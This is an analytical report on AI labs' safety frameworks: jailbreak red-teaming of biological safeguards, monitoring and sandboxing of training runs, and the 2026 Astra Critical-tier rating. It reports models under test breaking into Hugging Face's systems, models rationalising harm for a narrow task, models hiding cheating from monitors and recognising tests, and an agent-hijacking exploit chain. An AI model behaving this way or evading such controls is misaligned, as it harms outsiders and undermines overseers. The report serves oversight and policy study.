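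All four layers are designed to stop attackers who use OpenAI's own service. Someone who stole the weights could avoid them, so the High tier also requires security controls.

### What red teams found in 2025 and 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. OpenAI reports in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) that it gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, its internal rules on biological misuse, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also turned off account bans during the tests.

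With this help, AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and the work continued through the releases of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Some product configurations, for example, let harmful text pass in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI fixed those configurations, trained its classifiers further, and tested its monitoring against the universal jailbreaks AISI had found. The two teams met about once a week, and each round of attacks targeted a stronger version of the system.

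By the end of testing, AISI could still find universal attacks, but only with sophisticated techniques and after setting off many warnings. OpenAI concludes that its monitoring would probably flag a real attacker during this process and lead to a ban. That inference is reasonable, but it wasn't tested directly because the testers worked with bans switched off. A patient attacker might also spread the work over many accounts.

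The AI Security Institute (AISI) has seen the same trend across the industry. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that, for certain kinds of malicious request, one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other. AISI also reports finding vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

For Astra in 2026, OpenAI relied more on automated attacks. One part of this testing used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip. OpenAI also hired four private red-teaming organisations, none of which found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. The table gives the biology results for Astra and its predecessor. Scores are out of 100, and higher is better.

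| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: safe responses to severe requests | 94.3 | 99.8 |
| OpenAI: safe responses to dual-use requests | 91.1 | 97.0 |
| OpenAI: harmless requests not refused | 98.9 | 97.8 |
| OpenAI: resists jailbreaks, severe requests | 10.3 | 98.2 |
| OpenAI: resists jailbreaks, high-risk requests | 5.8 | 97.3 |
| SecureBio: harmful requests refused | 66.2 | 82.9 |
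| SecureBio: harmless requests allowed | 99.0 | 95.3 |

The jump in jailbreak resistance is probably smaller than it looks. OpenAI built the test attacks to beat its earlier models, so GPT-5.6 Sol was bound to do badly on them. Half of the attacks came from a program that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, which is some evidence that Astra learned more than how to recognise particular prompts. OpenAI ran the tests without its classifiers, so a jailbreak that succeeded might still fail in the real product.

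SecureBio's results are less favorable, even though it tested a version of Astra with safeguards in place. OpenAI and SecureBio probably disagree about which requests a model should refuse, and the 17 percent of SecureBio's requests that Astra did not refuse may not all be dangerous. But such disagreement is a good reason to have an outside group write the questions. A company that tests a model against its own definition of harm will learn whether the model follows its policy, but may learn little about whether the policy is strict enough.

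OpenAI might still consider such a result acceptable because each failed attempt gives it a chance to notice the account. Suppose a novice needs 20 harmful answers, and each attempt has a 17.1 percent chance of success, as in SecureBio's test. By a rough calculation, the novice would need about 117 attempts on average, and 97 would fail. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the same person would need about 59 attempts, and 39 would fail. A modest improvement in refusals can therefore make an attacker much easier to notice.

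The calculation does not hold if the attacker has a universal jailbreak, because almost every attempt then succeeds and there may be few failures to notice. It also depends on the monitoring detecting those failures. SecureBio counted some evasive answers as refusals, and those might not trigger a warning.

### How much is enough

None of the three companies requires its safeguards to remove the risk completely. In its legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", taking into account the likelihood and scale of the harm. OpenAI does not say what those levels are, but its staff must write down why the risk is acceptable and name foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold.

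The judgement also depends partly on what other companies have released. When the SAG assesses a model's safeguards, it looks at rival models that have crossed the same threshold and at public evidence of how well their makers protect them. Anthropic's red-teaming criterion similarly compared the information an attacker could get with what "other available tools" already offered. Blocking help on ChatGPT prevents less harm if a novice can get the same help from an unprotected model elsewhere.

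The baseline for comparing safeguards moves as other companies release models, unlike the baseline for OpenAI's High tier in biology, which is fixed at the tools of 2021. As more companies release capable models with weak protection, each can argue that its own model adds little danger, and the total danger can grow without any single release looking unreasonable. OpenAI sets conditions on lowering its requirements in response to a competitor, but the SAG can take rival models into account in any review.

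Outside testing gives the judgement some independence, though the companies control most of it. OpenAI commits to third-party testing of its safeguards only if it decides that a deployment warrants it and high-quality testing is available. Its first framework promised independent audits of its test results, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* accuses the company of ignoring that promise.

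Government testing is also voluntary. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have agreements with OpenAI that give them unusual access. CAISI has evaluated the company's models for dangerous cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, and has tested the security of its products. OpenAI's framework gives neither body the power to stop a launch. AISI's opinion that the biological safeguards became substantially stronger is valuable evidence of improvement, but it doesn't establish that they are strong enough.

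Critics object most strongly that the sections on safeguards set no required level of assurance. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that without one, "the PF isn't much of a commitment". "Sufficiently minimize" would be an appropriate goal for any danger, large or small, so it doesn't specify how strong the safeguards for a High model need to be. Another of the paper's criticisms is that the threshold is unclear, since it could apply to a model that enables 0.01 percent of novices to make a weapon or one that enables all of them, and those two models would need very different protection.

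The wording matters more now that new laws increasingly treat these frameworks as a way to hold companies to account, a trend that Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in their assessment of twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. A regulator can check whether OpenAI wrote a Safeguards Report, but would struggle to show that the safeguards in it were insufficient.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the revision as setting "stronger requirements" for what sufficient protection means in practice. The framework asks staff to set a minimum result for every safeguard, but staff choose those minimums for each deployment. The public summary for Astra reports how the safeguards scored, but not the minimums they had to meet.

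Anthropic's ASL-3 standard sets no numerical pass mark for red-teaming. Anthropic explains in a footnote that a sensible pass mark depends on the other defences, such as the quality of monitoring and the speed of the response to a jailbreak. A company that detects and fixes jailbreaks within an hour can tolerate more of them than one that takes a month, so the same pass mark could be too strict for one company and too lenient for another.

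It is also unclear how rigorous a safety case the science can support. Airlines and nuclear plants have decades of failure data, while each new AI model may behave in unexpected ways. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The paper concerns training, but the same difficulty applies to release.

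These replies explain why a company might not set a pass mark for each layer or promise a one-in-a-billion failure rate, but not why it can't state what the whole system should withstand. AISI already measures how much expert effort a jailbreak takes. A company could commit, for example, to releasing a High model only if skilled testers with biological training fail to find a universal jailbreak in 200 hours, and to closing within two days any that appear later. The numbers would be somewhat arbitrary and need regular revision, but outsiders could tell whether the company had met them and argue about whether 200 hours was enough.

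### What reopens a review

A safeguards decision applies to a particular model in a particular product, so a change to either can make the decision outdated. OpenAI may therefore review safeguards again after the same changes that lead it to retest a model, such as an unexpectedly strong update or looser terms of access, and after adding significant new features. For example, letting customers train a model further could weaken its refusals.

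New tools can change the risk even when the model stays the same. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI added a section to Astra's system card about "dots", agents that use Astra and run continuously. An agent that works for days gives an attacker different opportunities than a model that answers questions one at a time, and account monitoring designed for conversations may not suit such an agent.

European law adds a schedule for updating safety reports. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI says it will update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk has been materially undermined, which further training, new uses or serious incidents could do. For its most capable models, it also decides every six months whether an update is due. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed or if it plans to release a stronger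 model within a month. Companies now release models so often that the second exception could apply regularly, even though people may keep using the older model for much longer.

Discovered jailbreaks are harder to fit into a formal procedure because they are so common. In July 2025, CAISI found two unknown security flaws in ChatGPT agent. It first thought they were useless to an attacker, then found it could combine them with a technique for hijacking the AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites they had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

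In a case like that, a quick repair is more useful than a new report. But a series of quick repairs may be a sign that the original judgement was wrong. OpenAI promises to review whether its safeguards are sufficient if it finds "reasonable evidence" that they aren't working as expected, and it has a fast-track procedure for urgent cases. It doesn't say how many jailbreaks, or how serious a jailbreak, would count as evidence. The written justification that OpenAI prepares under its legal document should already name some conditions that would invalidate the decision. If OpenAI published those conditions at launch, users and regulators would know when to expect a new review.

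## What a tier requires during training and internal use

OpenAI's High tier mainly restricts release, while its Critical tier also requires safeguards during development, even for a model the company never plans to release. For a High model, OpenAI expects only "appropriate security controls" during development.

### From one risk score to two tiers

OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, also set separate limits on deployment and development, but it based both on a single score for the risk left after safeguards. Only a "critical" score stopped development. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz liked the separation and wanted the limits to leave room for abilities that testers miss.

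In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the single score with two judgements, one about what the model can do and one about whether the safeguards are good enough. Each tier's requirements vary by category.

| Category | What High requires | What Critical requires |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Security controls, plus misuse safeguards before external release | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
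| Cybersecurity | Security controls, misuse safeguards for external release, and safeguards against a misaligned model for large-scale internal use | The same |
| AI self-improvement | Security controls | The same |

Only cybersecurity has a High-tier rule for internal use. OpenAI reasons that a model good at hacking might get past the company's monitoring and sandboxes, the closed environments that limit what a model can reach. OpenAI could then lose its ability to track the other dangers too.

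For self-improvement, a High rating requires only security controls, even though a model that speeds up AI research will do much of that work inside the company. This makes little difference for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI rates High for self-improvement, because its Critical rating in cybersecurity already triggers stricter rules. A model that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at hacking would get weaker protection.

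At Critical, OpenAI must halt development only until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls. The framework elsewhere requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so presumably OpenAI must also put them in place before it resumes. But the framework sets no standard for Critical safeguards. Its sample safeguards are all for High, and OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

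In a post on 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra Critical in cybersecurity and described the safeguards for that level. By early December, the company had apparently still not published the rewritten framework.

### Why the release rules don't fit training

During training and internal use, a company has to secure the model's weights and control what the model can access, because refusals, classifiers and account bans mostly guard against misuse by customers.

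Research can also be riskier than ordinary use because a model in training hasn't finished the safety training and reviews that OpenAI requires for release. OpenAI gives two more reasons for stricter controls, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Researchers sometimes run models on a larger scale than customers do, and OpenAI's example is a team of 10,000 agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in fluid mathematics. Training also involves a huge number of actions that no person checks one by one.

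Testing is harder as well, because the model keeps changing. Suppose a company tests a training run every four weeks and needs another two weeks to run the tests and study the results. A model that crosses the threshold just after one test could go six weeks before anyone acts. To avoid that, the company would have to act on a warning score set below the threshold by a margin of at least:

margin = rate of improvement × (time between tests + time to act)

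OpenAI's scores on hacking puzzles rose by 49 points in about three months of 2025, or nearly four points a week. At that pace, a six-week delay calls for a margin of about 23 points. This figure is only illustrative, since the scores came from two released models rather than a single training run, and a new ability may appear suddenly. Still, it shows why a rule that waits for a confirmed tier works worse in training than at release. A company can delay a launch until the results are in, whereas a training run keeps changing the model while staff review earlier scores.

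OpenAI applies its rules for the Critical tier to models it forecasts will reach that tier, as well as to those that already have. But a forecast is easier to dispute than a test result, and the researchers best placed to make it may well want to finish the training run.

### Guarding the weights

OpenAI's security controls for High models are mostly standard practice at careful technology companies. Staff may have only the access their jobs require, and must log in from managed devices with multi-factor authentication. Several people must approve changes to critical infrastructure. On-call staff watch for intrusions around the clock, and outside auditors regularly check the controls. OpenAI must also assess who might attack it, including its own employees, and update that assessment as threats change.

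OpenAI does not say how capable an attacker these measures should stop, whereas each of Anthropic's ASL security standards specifies the kind of attacker. A list of practices like OpenAI's is easier to audit, but a company could follow every item and still lose the model weights to a well-funded intelligence agency. Anthropic's approach states the actual goal, but it is hard to show that a company has met it until someone tries to break in and fails.

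Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, these standards did not depend on whether a model was released, because the main danger at a threshold such as AI R&D-4 was what a model might do inside Anthropic. Since the February 2026 rewrite, reaching a new threshold no longer triggers the next fixed level of security. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July, as its current policy.

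Google DeepMind also defines security levels by the attacker they should withstand, using a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute. In the September 2025 version of its framework, it recommended roughly the second level for its weapons and cyber thresholds, the third for models that accelerate AI research and the fourth for models that automate it. A reason for the higher levels is that someone who steals a model that can do AI research may be able to use it to build better models, including ones with dangerous abilities that the original lacked.

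Meta's February 2025 framework had a blunter stop rule. A model was Critical if it would uniquely enable one of the company's catastrophic scenarios and Meta could not reduce the risk enough. Meta would then stop development, limit access to a small number of experts and protect the model from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. If a model was High, Meta would keep it in-house but could continue to work on it. These tiers measured the risk left after safeguards, as OpenAI's did in 2023, so a dangerous ability alone would not stop development.

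Most frameworks include conditions for halting development, at least on paper. METR counts a policy as including such conditions if the company commits to stop when worrying capabilities emerge before suitable protections are ready. Google DeepMind's security recommendations, by contrast, mainly specify how well the company should protect a model while development continues.

### Before staff can use a model

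Once staff start using a model for real work, it usually gets access to far more of the company's systems. OpenAI's framework sets a condition for this only if the model is High in cybersecurity and the use is "large-scale". For each plausible way the model could cause severe harm, OpenAI must then support at least one of five claims:

- The model cannot carry out the harmful task by itself.
- It has good values and applies them in unfamiliar situations.
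- It reliably follows instructions, and those instructions rule out the harm.
- People and other AI systems would notice a harmful action and stop it.
- The model lacks the permissions or connections it would need.

The last two are easier to test than the model's values. Testers can train an agent to be hostile, or play the part of one themselves, and count how often the monitors catch it. They can also run what OpenAI calls "canary evaluations", in which a model tries to defeat weaker copies of the real security controls. If the model fails, the real controls will probably hold.

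OpenAI presents these tests as examples, not a fixed checklist, and leaves "large-scale" undefined. A thousand engineers using a coding assistant would surely count. It is less clear whether one agent working unattended for a week with access to the company's source code would count, although that could be more dangerous.

Google DeepMind's equivalent condition, for high-risk internal use, covers only models that reach a threshold for AI research.

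Anthropic reviews a model before deploying it internally. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argues that the kinds of misalignment it considers most relevant are more likely to cause catastrophic harm through its own use of its models than through customers' use. Its protections include monitoring of internal use, reviews of proposed code changes, sandboxes, and classifiers that can block an action. Some of the monitoring also covers training and evaluations.

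These reviews concern some of the strongest models in existence. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were already making heavy use of an unreleased model stronger than Claude Mythos 5 by August. At the same time, Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for a risk that includes a model tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions. A release review would not have covered the staff's use of this model, because it had not been released.

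### Triggers that are not tiers

Since August 2026, OpenAI has also required safeguards on grounds other than a model reaching High or Critical. The first is a comparison with an earlier model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company now monitors all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Reinforcement learning is the training stage in which a model attempts tasks, often with tools, and learns from its scores.

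The monitoring programs examine the model's internal activations at every token, a small piece of text that the model reads or writes. They should alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI puts the overhead at about 20 percent of the computing power being monitored, so a run that used to take ten weeks would take about twelve on the same hardware. The company's total computing would rise by less, for example by 5 percent if monitored runs account for a quarter of it.

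Comparing a model with an existing one is much simpler than applying a tier, because nobody has to decide what counts as "many" hardened systems or wait for a study with novices. But OpenAI still has to estimate the strength of a model it hasn't finished training. According to Constantin, the company had not been monitoring the research model behind its July incident because it underestimated what the model could do.

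Incidents are the second kind of trigger. In 2026, models in training or under test at OpenAI and Anthropic reached systems they were not supposed to reach, and both companies responded without first reclassifying a model. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated one of these incidents, then added two independent layers of blocking measures.

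日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and that a person began to look at it three minutes later. Staff stopped the task after two and a half hours, so most of the delay came from deciding what to do rather than from detection.

OpenAI has since described a central "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher has not built a stop function into an experiment. Output from frontier models also stops if the Control Room itself fails. A fast switch would have saved little time in September unless someone had been ready to use it. OpenAI now also stops the work automatically when monitoring detects that a model in a closed environment has reached the internet, which is more useful in a case like that one.

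Anthropic also changed its practices. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models, which rationalised their actions and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic planned to have METR review the cases independently. None of this required a capability threshold, and Anthropic doesn't have one for cyberattacks.

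An incident provides better evidence than most tests because it shows what a model did in a real system. But a company that relied mainly on incidents would be waiting for something to go wrong, which the frameworks were meant to avoid.

### The September guidelines on training runs

On 28 September, during the halt, OpenAI proposed a check that comes before any incident. Companies would need "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, the kind of structured argument that Google DeepMind uses for release. The requirement would apply whatever the model's tier.

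According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news account of the guidelines, the argument has to cover training, containment and monitoring. For training, staff and AI agents should check the tasks and scoring for flaws that would reward a model for cheating, and watch for models that recognise a test and change their behaviour to suit it. Containment includes repeated test attacks on the sandbox and records of the agents' actions that nobody can alter. Monitoring has to catch nearly all known kinds of misaligned behaviour, with a deadline for responding to each priority alert. If nobody acknowledges the alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

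Another staff member then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and making a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must reply. The case then goes to several senior leaders, such as the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run.

This is stricter than the arrangement for releases, where the Safety Advisory Group only advises the chief executive. Suppose three leaders review a dangerous run and each independently has an even chance of spotting the problem. At least one of them will spot it seven times out of eight (1 − 0.5^3), but a majority vote would stop the run only half the time. Individual vetoes also cause more false alarms. If each leader wrongly objects to 10 percent of safe runs, individual vetoes would block about 27 percent of them, compared with about 3 percent under a majority vote.

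In practice, reviewers are not independent, because they read the same documents and work for the same company. The dissent report helps with the shared documents by giving reviewers a second account of the risk. OpenAI tries to address the shared employer by holding the leaders in charge of a run accountable for its safety case and for any incident, and by including both in their performance reviews. That may make the leaders more careful, but it could also make them slower to call something an incident.

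A new security hole can invalidate an approved case, so OpenAI should have a plan ready to pause every affected run. Auditors and the board's Safety and Security Committee should get enough access to check the case's claims. After a serious incident, researchers should look for the cause by changing parts of the training and seeing whether the behaviour goes away. OpenAI should publish the findings and notify any outsiders affected as soon as possible.

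凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) also reports OpenAI's recommendation that companies be able to trace everything a model has produced or graded. Companies often use one model to write training data for another, or to grade its answers. If the first model turns out to be misaligned, its faults may already have passed to the second, and tracing would let companies undo the damage. Release safeguards don't address this harm, because it occurs between two models that the public may never see.

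OpenAI was still putting the recommendations into practice when it published them, and expected to revise them within weeks. It was also working on a framework to codify them. Until OpenAI codifies them, they are closer to a statement of good practice than to the commitments in the Preparedness Framework.

### The November account of three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the company's protections change as a model moves from research to internal deployment, then external deployment. Before each move, the model must pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group may check these decisions. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

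During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it doesn't think it can yet depend on alignment alone to prevent harm. It trains frontier models inside three layers of isolation. A sandbox restricts the model's permissions, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI regularly tests this isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to break out.

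Internal deployment removes much of that isolation. A model may gain access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. 日本時事新聞 describes two kinds of test that a model undergoes beforehand. One checks for specific failures, such as evading a security restriction. The other replays records of real work in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to measure how the model tends to behave.

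A model may behave well only because it recognises a test, and replayed coding sessions give it fewer clues than invented scenarios do. But past sessions contain only the opportunities for misbehaviour that earlier models and users encountered, and a stronger model with wider access could find new ones.

OpenAI also tests how easy a model is to monitor. If a model writes down its intention to cheat while reasoning through a problem, a monitor can catch it. A model that cheats just as often but leaves the intention out of its written reasoning is more dangerous, though both would get the same score on a test that counted only cheating. Training a model not to write down such intentions could easily make matters worse, because the model might learn to hide them and cheat anyway.

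Employees work under some of the same restrictions as customers. OpenAI applies its public classifiers for cyber misuse and biological weapons to internal use, and it generally requires staff who use Codex to turn on a tool that flags risky actions and sends them back to the user. This goes further than Google DeepMind's reliance on background checks, because it guards against people who steal an employee's account as well as malicious employees. OpenAI also monitors all internal use of frontier models, looking especially for attempts to send confidential data outside the company.

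For external deployment, OpenAI adds broader safety tests, automated attacks and, for the most capable models, outside testing. It also reviews the alerts from the internal stage. Internal use therefore serves partly as a trial before release, which gives the company another reason to monitor it carefully.

### Release and training triggers compared

The table covers the main triggers at the four companies. OpenAI introduced the ones without a tier between August and November 2026.

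| Event | Tier | Main threat | Evidence | Who decides | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases a model | High or Critical | Misuse by customers | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report | Chief executive, advised by the SAG | No release until safeguards are sufficient |
| OpenAI develops a High model | High | Theft | Capability tests | Chief executive, advised by the SAG | Security controls |
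| OpenAI begins large-scale internal use | High in cybersecurity | Unauthorised action by the model | Safeguards Report on misalignment | Chief executive, advised by the SAG | Misalignment safeguards |
| OpenAI continues development | Critical, reached or forecast | Theft, malicious insiders, unauthorised action | Tests and forecasts | Chief executive, advised by the SAG | Halt until OpenAI specifies safeguards, which then apply during development |
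| OpenAI runs reinforcement learning | None: model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Unauthorised action | Comparison with Sol | Standing rule | Continuous monitoring |
| OpenAI starts or continues a frontier training run | None | Unauthorised action | Safety case and dissent report | Senior leaders, each with a veto | No run without approval |
| Nobody answers a priority alert | None | Unauthorised action | Monitoring | Automatic | The run pauses |
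| OpenAI moves a model to internal use | None | Unauthorised action, data leaks | Alignment and monitorability tests | Safety review, which the SAG may check | Model stays in research if it fails |
| Anthropic finds a threshold reached (version 2.2) | AI R&D-4 | Theft, sabotage | Capability assessment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | ASL-3 security and an argument about misalignment |
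| Google DeepMind begins high-risk internal use | CCL for AI research | Unauthorised action | Safety case | Governance body | Deployment safeguards |
| Meta continues development (2025 framework) | Meta's Critical | Catastrophic misuse | Assessment of remaining risk | Senior leaders | Development stops |

Release triggers generally depend on how dangerous a model is, whereas OpenAI's newer training triggers mostly depend on whether it is at the frontier. The training triggers therefore apply before anyone has determined the model's tier.

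### Whether Critical comes too late

Critics of the two-tier rule object that a model can be dangerous in training long before it is Critical, and OpenAI's own experience supports them. The research model mainly responsible for the July incident was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had not yet designated any model Critical. For a model like that, the written framework required security controls, which mostly protect the weights. It might also have required misalignment safeguards if a cybersecurity test counted as large-scale internal deployment, but it probably didn't count.

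AISI, the British government's AI testing body, also warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress has outpaced several of the industry's practices for managing risk, and that risks now emerge during development itself. It wants to help companies develop better practices that could later become formal standards, but it is not trying to impose requirements.

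The main argument for waiting is cost. Most training runs and early copies of a model pose little danger, and a company that protected all of them as if they were Critical would waste a great deal of money. It would also slow research, because scientists who study a model need to take it apart, remove its refusals and try it in unusual settings, and every extra approval delays them. Some of the lost work would be safety research. A company that can't observe how a model behaves with real tools may learn about its faults only after release.

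That is a good argument against halting development early, but a much weaker one against monitoring and containment. At 20 percent overhead, monitoring would use as much computing time over 55 days of training as was lost in the September halt, which lasted about 11 days. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI could have used the idle computers for something else during the halt. Even so, one serious incident can take up as much computing time as several weeks of monitoring, before counting any harm to outsiders.

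It probably makes sense to start the less burdensome protections early and save the most disruptive ones for strong evidence of danger. A company could monitor and isolate every frontier run, require tests before internal use, and reserve a full halt for Critical models or serious incidents. OpenAI has largely adopted this approach since August, in effect admitting that its tiers started some protections too late.

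But these newer rules are outside the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI can change them without following its procedure for revising that document. In its legal document, OpenAI says only that its risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's life, including during development. This gives outsiders little basis for holding the company to its September guidelines. OpenAI could fix much of this by adding the guidelines to the new framework, especially if it also published the scores a model needs before staff can use it.

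A company that adopts strict rules when its rivals do not may also fall behind them. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* reports OpenAI's statement that pausing the training and evaluation of its best models hurt its competitive position. Its proposed remedy, from 30 November, is for all developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before they continue past each shared threshold. The first check would be whether people can still monitor the model well enough. OpenAI has not yet said what a developer would need to show to pass.

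## OpenAI's Astra: from a suspected to a confirmed Critical tier

Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, and it triggered safeguards inside the company and at release. OpenAI confirmed the rating 26 days after suspecting it and released the model two days later.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI models under test break into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company |
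| 6 August | OpenAI concludes that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces this and tightens its controls on Astra |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training and a hold on its largest planned run |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirms that Astra is Critical |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |

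### The July incident and the August suspicion

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI, the models that broke in included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills at the time and had deliberately made them less likely to refuse. Astra was not involved.

OpenAI responded by stopping its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each workload before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, including some of Astra's training.

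The suspicion about Astra came from a separate set of tests in early August. OpenAI reached its conclusion overnight, after a few days of evaluations and expert assessments, and published it the next day with a list of changes:

- stricter security for its stronger models, including isolated test environments, limited network and tool access, and better protection and encryption of the weights
- a pause on any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet these requirements
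- monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation, with staff able to interrupt risky activity
- testing by government agencies and selected AI safety organisations, with recommended security controls for outside testers who ran the riskier evaluations.

OpenAI also expanded its testing of the safeguards it would need for release. It took all of these steps while it only suspected that Astra had reached the Critical tier. After earlier precautionary classifications, OpenAI had mostly added protections to products, but this time it also stopped some of its own research.

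### What the tier caused and what the incident caused

The two events came so close together that it is hard to separate their effects, and OpenAI's explanations differ slightly. On 18 August, the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that it had paused the training after the incident to harden its training infrastructure.

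The later explanation is more specific, and it fits the 7 August announcement, which did not mention a general pause in reinforcement learning, so the incident was probably the main cause of the two-week pause.

The suspected tier and the incident probably both led OpenAI to hold the largest run. The run was for future versions of Astra, so the suspected tier made it look more dangerous. But OpenAI said it held the run because it wanted a more secure training environment and better evidence that the models were aligned, and the incident had raised doubts about both. OpenAI restarted the run once its new requirements were in place, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

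Other measures resulted more clearly from the tier. On 7 August, OpenAI extended its monitoring from training and evaluation to every use of Astra with tools. It also applied its strictest security level to work involving Astra and to all other cyber-related work. A significant number of Astra workloads were still paused on 18 August because they did not meet that level. OpenAI gave safety and alignment research priority in the move to the new environments.

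OpenAI also restricted its own staff's use of Astra. The model had to pass new alignment tests before employees could use it as a coding agent, and only a limited group had access at first.

eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* calls the pause "narrower than the word implies", since it covered particular kinds of training and smaller-scale work continued. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) questions whether a temporary pause was enough. It quotes Dan Shipper, chief executive of the media and software company Every, as saying that researchers were worried because the problem seemed more widespread and longer-lasting than they had first thought.

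### The evidence for a Critical rating

OpenAI's models had saturated the automated tests it used for the High tier, so it had to replace them. One replacement, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model must turn each flaw into a working attack. It earns partial credit for intermediate steps and full marks if any of five attempts succeeds completely. Astra scored 100 percent, even at the lowest reasoning level OpenAI tested.

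A model could get a perfect score without succeeding on every attempt. If it succeeds in 60 percent of its attempts on each flaw, its chance of at least one success in five attempts is about 99 percent (1 − 0.4^5) per flaw, and its chance of a perfect score across all 41 flaws is roughly two in three.

OpenAI also worried that Astra had learned about some of these flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore assembled a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws, all disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff.

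Astra scored 39 percent on the new set, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a review of the launch by the technology site noze. The drop from 100 percent probably overstates the effect of contamination. OpenAI describes the new results as rates of complete attacks, whereas the old score takes the best of five attempts and gives partial credit. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. Astra still did much better than Sol on the new set, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

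Those two discoveries are closer to the Critical definition than either benchmark score, because the definition concerns unknown flaws and the benchmarks start from known ones. OpenAI also ran longer tests in which Astra had to find flaws for itself in a widely used browser and an operating system. Astra had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. OpenAI's experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the research.

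Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack. It succeeded against the public release after another 12 hours. Astra took less than 12 hours to find previously unknown flaws in the operating system and use one to gain full control from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers and withheld the product names.

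Another test, Sandbox Bench, is more relevant to safety inside OpenAI. Its 22 challenges are based on the kinds of software the company uses in its internal systems, and all but one involve unknown flaws. Astra solved 10 and Sol solved one. OpenAI says further layers of isolation surround this software. Even so, the result is a good reason to strengthen those layers before training a more capable model.

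Outside tests by the security company Irregular showed a similar improvement. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real systems, compared with 34 for Sol. The successful attacks exploited unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the company's seven hardest challenges.

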